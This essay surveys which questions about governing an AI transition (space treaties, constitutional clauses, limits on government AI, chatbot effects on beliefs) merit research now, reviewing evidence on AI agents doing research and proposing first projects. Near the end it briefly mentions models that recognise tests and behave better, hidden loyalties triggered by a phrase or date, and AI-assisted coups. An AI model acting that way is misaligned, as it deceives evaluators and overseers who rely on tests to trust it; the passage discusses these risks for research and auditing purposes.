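In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the argument applies to many kinds of work. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand will make a difference only until it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also mostly leave nanotechnology and technologies that shape people's preferences for later, because both will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion. They still want a few people to understand these technologies, in case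 the technologies affect something more urgent.

They advise against waiting if a problem will arrive before AI that can solve it. For example, AI might disrupt public debate before anyone has AI that can help govern it. A country also couldn't recover from an AI-assisted coup by asking a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, since the people who had seized power would control the superintelligence.

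Waiting is also a mistake if the chance to act disappears first. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, and a treaty or a new institution can take years to negotiate, however good the AI advisers are. Terms of office last for years, so most of the people in charge when superintelligence arrives will have taken office beforehand.

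Early work can also change how soon AI helps and whom it helps. Researchers who collect good data or write precise questions might get useful answers a few months sooner, which matters a great deal if AI is doing years of research in a month. Rules on procurement or data privacy might stop officials from using the best AI at a critical moment, and somebody could fix those rules now. People also need time to learn, because if they stay in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know.

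These conditions are too easily met to help anyone choose between whole fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply them to eight of their ten grand challenges, all except abundance and the unknown unknowns. The conditions are more useful for single decisions. Even if space governance as a whole is urgent, some decisions within it could wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a while or without wide approval. Reaching that agreement would be urgent, but if countries signed it, they could put off deciding who gets the galaxies until superintelligence could help.

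### How well AI does this kind of research

The length of the wait depends on the kind of research, and for many problems in mathematics it is already over. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Those OpenAI Math Results* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems on 6 October 2026, and that the average result took about three hours of computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz complained that the writing was impossible to follow without AI help, but still expected to learn a lot. A badly written proof can still be correct, and a computer can check it if a person or an AI writes it in a formal language.

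A computer cannot check in the same way whether a world government should expire after ten years. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates experiments from conceptual research, which uses theory and judgement to work out what to aim for. He thinks current AI is well suited to experiments, but that conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a reliable signal of progress. He puts macrostrategy, the study of civilisation's largest strategic choices, in this harder group. Much of the work on lock-in and post-AGI governance belongs there too.

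In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith makes a similar distinction. People are good at evaluating ordinary science, and better still at evaluating work that aims only to raise a number. They have a much weaker record of evaluating philosophy and futurism, where experts seldom reach a consensus. If people can't tell good work from bad, they will find it hard to train an AI to do good work or to know when it has succeeded.

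Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this on a neighbouring subject. They gave the main research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers to AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one paper to each agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and more for the computers that ran its experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rejected both.

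Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agents proposed directions close to those of the original researchers, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems.

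Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for taking a side in the debate over self-improving AI. Developers have since released stronger models, so the mid-2026 result may already be out of date. Still, the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, so an AI may be a useful critic before it can run a project.

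How much this speeds up research depends on the project. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose that searching the literature, coding data and running models takes up 30% of a project, and AI does all of it 100 times faster. The project as a whole becomes only

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/100) ≈ 1.4

times as fast. If those tasks make up 90% of the project, it becomes about nine times as fast. A political scientist who has to read hundreds of constitutions therefore gains far more from today's AI than a philosopher who is trying to decide what a good constitution would be for.

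Philosophers disagree about how soon AI will be able to do their work. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, knows of no well-documented case in which AI has solved a philosophical problem. He is still optimistic, because AI can turn published theories into formal ones and search for counterexamples on a scale no person could match. He considers decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence, among the most promising areas. That would include bargaining models like Moorhouse's, which are mostly decision theory.

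*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a working prototype called Pensatura. The system already processes about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and its first subject is how much independence to give AI in research. It records each argument's premises and objections, and uses the proof checker Lean on the arguments it can formalise. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that a premise such as "a larger happy population is always better" is true. Clay is asking philosophers to help define success, which mathematicians did not have to do first.

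*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) may offer a way round this. It starts from the observation that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on which arguments for it are good. For example, a utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism may both recognise the same objection as important. The dataset includes ratings of 478 AI-written critiques, which developers could use to test models or train better ones. There is also some evidence that AI is better at ethics than its critics claim. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines a test built on 1,000 moral dilemmas, with marking schemes by professional philosophers, and concludes that reports of poor performance were overstated.

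Experts might be slow to accept good work by AI. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a small study that followed 16 philosophers for three years. As they came to recognise AI's formal competence, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their standards because AI had met them, or they may have learned which parts of philosophy matter most. Either way, governments that wait for experts to endorse AI's answers could still be waiting long after AI is able to give good ones.

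The gap between AI's abilities in mathematics and in conceptual work could also close quickly. James Tillman, writing in Forethought's newsletter in November, argues that some models now keep improving when given far more computing power for a task than they typically used per task in training. He expects the largest gains where small steps forward are easy to recognise, as in mathematics, but thinks the method will spread as AI gets better at noticing subtle differences in quality. It is unclear whether that will take one year or ten.

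### The dispute over space

People disagree most about whether early research can achieve anything in space governance. Optimists say it is clear what to do: work out which rules would be good, persuade the experts, and lobby for laws and treaties. The great powers compete mainly over near-term matters such as satellites and lunar bases. Few officials or companies yet have a stake in other star systems, so a small group could have an unusually large influence on the rules there. But officials may not want to discuss a subject in which they have no stake.

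Stone wrote *Space Governance is not a cause area* as one of the optimists, despite the title. In the discussion below it, he listed problems that could become serious by the 2030s. China, Russia and the United States disagree about how to claim sites for bases at the Moon's south pole. Mining companies could accidentally change asteroids' orbits, and he knows of no policy to prevent this. Rocket exhaust and mining could scatter dust over the first human footprints on the Moon, although putting a small box around some of them would preserve most of their value.

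One reader, who expected to have a say in commercial research grants in this area, agreed that such problems are real but doubted that more research would help. The reader thought the obstacle was that countries can't coordinate or enforce what they have agreed. The reader pointed out that everybody in the space business already knows that testing anti-satellite weapons is a terrible idea, and governments have tested them anyway. SpaceX's American licence already requires it to bring down its old satellites, and more studies would not stop Elon Musk from getting rid of the regulator and ignoring the rule.

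The reader is probably right about weapons, since governments understand the danger and test them anyway. The objection is much weaker for asteroid orbits, because no one has written a rule to enforce. It is weaker still for the footprints, since the great powers would give up almost nothing by protecting them.

A second objection is that AGI will make early work on space pointless. Either it will be wise enough to redesign the rules, or something will have gone so badly wrong that space is the least of anyone's problems. Stone replied that AI might become good at building things long before anyone trusts it to govern, and that three kinds of advantage could persist even after AGI:

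- physical access to asteroids, fuel depots, the lunar poles and launch sites
- institutions, because governments with AI advisers will start from whatever arrangements exist when AGI arrives
- military positions, such as sensors and interceptors that one side has already placed in orbit

The critic answered that the same reasoning applies to dictatorships, class differences and every other advantage on Earth, so there is no reason to single out space. The critic is right that the danger is not unique to space, but research priorities also depend on how easily people can reduce it. A few lawyers might influence a set of space principles that diplomats are still drafting, but they are much less likely to end a dictatorship.

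The three advantages also depend in different ways on when AGI arrives. In 2026 nobody has a mine or fuel depot on the Moon, so if AGI comes within a few years, there will be few early claims to preserve. Stone accepts this, and says that early work matters more if the intelligence explosion comes closer to 2060 than to 2030. His point about institutions holds even if AGI comes soon, because the United Nations working group is due to finish its principles in 2027, and the last major space treaty has lasted almost 60 years with little change. Lawyers with views on asteroid mining therefore have more reason to act soon than engineers with plans for a Dyson swarm.

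### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for a research question:

1. Will somebody make the decision before AI can do the research better?
2. Does the researcher have data or a formal model to work with?
3. Could evidence or a counterexample prove the result wrong?
4. Could somebody act on the answer?

The tests partly conflict. People can make progress now on questions with good data and checkable answers, but AI will probably take over those questions soonest, so the ones with no deadline are best left for AI. AI may take longer to take over questions whose answers nobody can check, but people have made slow progress on those too. The best questions to study now have checkable answers and early deadlines.

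The table below applies the tests to ten questions from earlier sections. The verdicts are rough, especially on deadlines, because nobody knows when AI will be able to do the research.

| Question | Decision due early? | Data or model? | Could it be proved wrong? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What limits should apply to government AI? | Yes, with defence bills every year | Some | Partly, if somebody finds a loophole | Legislators |
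| Do AI models refuse unlawful orders? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers and the agencies that buy from them |
| Which founding clauses last? | Probably | Yes | Yes | People drafting new institutions |
| Do chatbots narrow their users' beliefs? | Yes, if it is already happening | Yes | Yes | Developers |
| Do an AI's values survive retraining? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for present models | Developers |
| How much may one miner take under Article II? | Yes, by 2027 | Treaties and past practice | Partly | Diplomats |
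| Could one country lock others out of space? | Perhaps | Yes | Partly | Defence ministries and negotiators |
| Can rivals agree to share power before AGI? | Yes | Yes | The model, yes; the forecast, no | A few governments |
| How long should people reflect on their values? | Mostly no | Hardly any | Hardly | Nobody yet |
| How should people divide the galaxies? | No, if launches can wait | Some models | In places | Nobody yet |

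Refusal of unlawful orders, founding clauses and belief feedback are the most productive topics to study now. Researchers can already get data on each, and a clear result could prove a prediction wrong. Limits on government AI are harder to test but may be more important, since a legislature could adopt one next year. The length of reflection is the least productive topic. It would rank higher if countries had to decide soon how long to pause AI development, although researchers would still lack data.

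### What a first project might look like

Each of these projects should take a small team a few months. Several would produce only a pilot, but researchers can often learn from a pilot that the full study would not work.

| Question | Method and first project | Suited to | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI | Legal drafting: write one clause that caps how many machines an officer may command, and pay former officers to find ways round it | Lawyers with military or police experience | The clause is sound but no legislator wants it |
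| Unlawful orders | Testing: give current models 200 lawful and 200 unlawful orders, set in several countries | Constitutional lawyers and machine learning researchers | Models recognise the test and behave better than usual |
| Founding clauses | Survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last): code the renewal and amendment rules of several hundred constitutions | Political scientists and statisticians | Stable countries choose different clauses to begin with |
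| Chatbot beliefs | Randomised trial: pilot a browser extension that varies the answers people see | Psychologists and statisticians | Too few people take part for long enough |
| Values after retraining | Experiment: train a small open model through ten generations, each partly on text by the one before | Machine learning researchers | Larger models behave differently |
| Article II | Treaty interpretation: collect what governments have said about samples and mining, then draft a numerical limit | International lawyers | The great powers ignore it |
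| Lock-out | Simulation: rebuild the published cost estimate with ships and mobile launch sites | Aerospace engineers and operations researchers | The answer only repeats the assumed growth rate |
| Power-sharing | Bargaining experiment: let pairs negotiate while their odds of winning change | Economists | Governments behave differently from volunteers |
| Length of reflection | Argument mapping: ask people on both sides to rate the same arguments | Philosophers | Nobody can tell whether the map helped |
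| Galaxies | Mechanism design (the economics of writing rules for selfish players): search four allocation schemes for ways to cheat | Economists and philosophers | Values settle the question, and the analysis does not |

A historian could use existing data to discover that a founding clause has a large effect on whether constitutions survive, but could not rule out a small effect. Suppose half of all constitutions contain a certain clause, and the clause lowers the yearly risk of failure by 30%. A researcher would need about 250 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of significance. About 900 national constitutions have been written since 1789, and probably more than 250 of them have failed. If the clause lowers the risk by only 10%, the researcher would need about 2,800 failures, roughly three times the number of national constitutions ever written.

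Differences between countries are harder to control for. Perhaps Norwegians would have kept any constitution for two centuries. A researcher could compare constitutions within the same country, or look at cases where the drafters copied a clause from a neighbour without much thought. Neither method works perfectly, and more computing power would not increase the number of countries available to study.

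Qiu, He and colleagues associated each chatbot update with a drop in diversity of about a seventh of a standard deviation. A trial would need about 770 people in each of two groups to detect an effect of that size, and four times as many to detect one half as large. A few months is enough for a pilot with perhaps 200 people, mainly to find out how many keep the extension installed.

Tests of whether a model refuses unlawful orders have a different limit. If it refuses all 200, the researcher can be 95% confident only that it would obey fewer than about 1.5% of similar orders. Showing that it would obey fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 refusals in a row. Even those would not rule out a secret loyalty, which might take effect only after a particular phrase or on a particular date. But if a model agreed even once to detain legislators, its developer would have something specific to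 fix.

The main danger in lock-out modelling is false precision. The results depend almost entirely on how fast industry in space could double, and nobody has data on that. A useful study would work out which doubling times make a lock-out possible at each launch price, rather than estimate an overall probability. Publication is also a problem. Stone has not released his model of Dyson swarm construction, partly because the work is unfinished and partly because he is unsure whether it is safe to tell people that a swarm is easier to build than they thought. But withholding a model prevents other researchers from checking and correcting it. A compromise is to publish the defender's costs and share the rest privately.

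Some work on how to allocate galaxies can continue. Finding that a scheme rewards people for copying themselves takes an afternoon, and is best done before anyone becomes attached to the scheme. A few people are enough for this, much as MacAskill and Moorhouse want only a few people to study nanotechnology. The probe agreement deserves more of their time, because it would let everyone else leave the allocation question until later.

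Some researchers could instead prepare these questions for AI to study. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting training data, designing tests of conceptual research, or proposing good ideas for such tests. For example, a researcher could take 50 old constitutional proposals whose later fate is known, remove the names and dates, and ask a model to predict what went wrong. The model might recognise the famous ones, so obscure provincial constitutions would be better. Cotton-Barratt warns that AI that is better at conceptual research could also speed up dangerous technologies, but thinks the work is probably worth doing.

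### What outsiders can do, and what they cannot

An outsider can start on most of these projects without anyone's permission. Constitutions, treaties and court judgments are public, anyone can download and retrain an open model, and volunteers for a bargaining experiment are inexpensive to recruit. Lawyers have the widest choice of projects, since they could lead the work on government AI and Article II and would be essential to the tests of unlawful orders. Philosophers are most useful when they work with someone who knows what a court, a general or a mining company would actually do.

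The most common mistake is probably to start without building on earlier work. Stone notes that new contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum often underestimate how much earlier work its discussions build on. For people who want to enter the space field, he recommends the Space Generation Advisory Council, which has project groups on law, policy and safety. Newcomers could learn from its members how a licensing office works, and could tell them about self-copying factories, which most of them will never have thought about.

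Some questions need access that outsiders don't have. Only a developer knows which conversations went into each version of its chatbot. The developer could train two versions, one with recent user messages and one without, and compare them. An outsider can test whether a model obeys an unlawful order, but looking properly for a hidden loyalty requires examining the training records and the weights.

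Governments hold other information that this research needs. An outsider can draft a cap on how many machines one officer commands, but only officials know how many the military has and who gives them orders. The capabilities of American weapons in orbit are also secret. A researcher with a security clearance could learn more about these weapons but would be able to publish less. For lock-out, the most valuable private figure may be what a Starship launch costs SpaceX, which the company has reason to keep from its competitors.

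Researchers with inside access also face pressure. An employee who studies whether the company's own model could help its chief executive seize power depends on that chief executive for a salary, and perhaps for permission to publish. Six AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. These auditors should see more than the public does, and they may face less pressure than employees because they won't be on the staff. A lawyer or machine learning researcher working for one of the auditors could ask to examine training records for hidden loyalties, if the company's contract with the auditor allows it.
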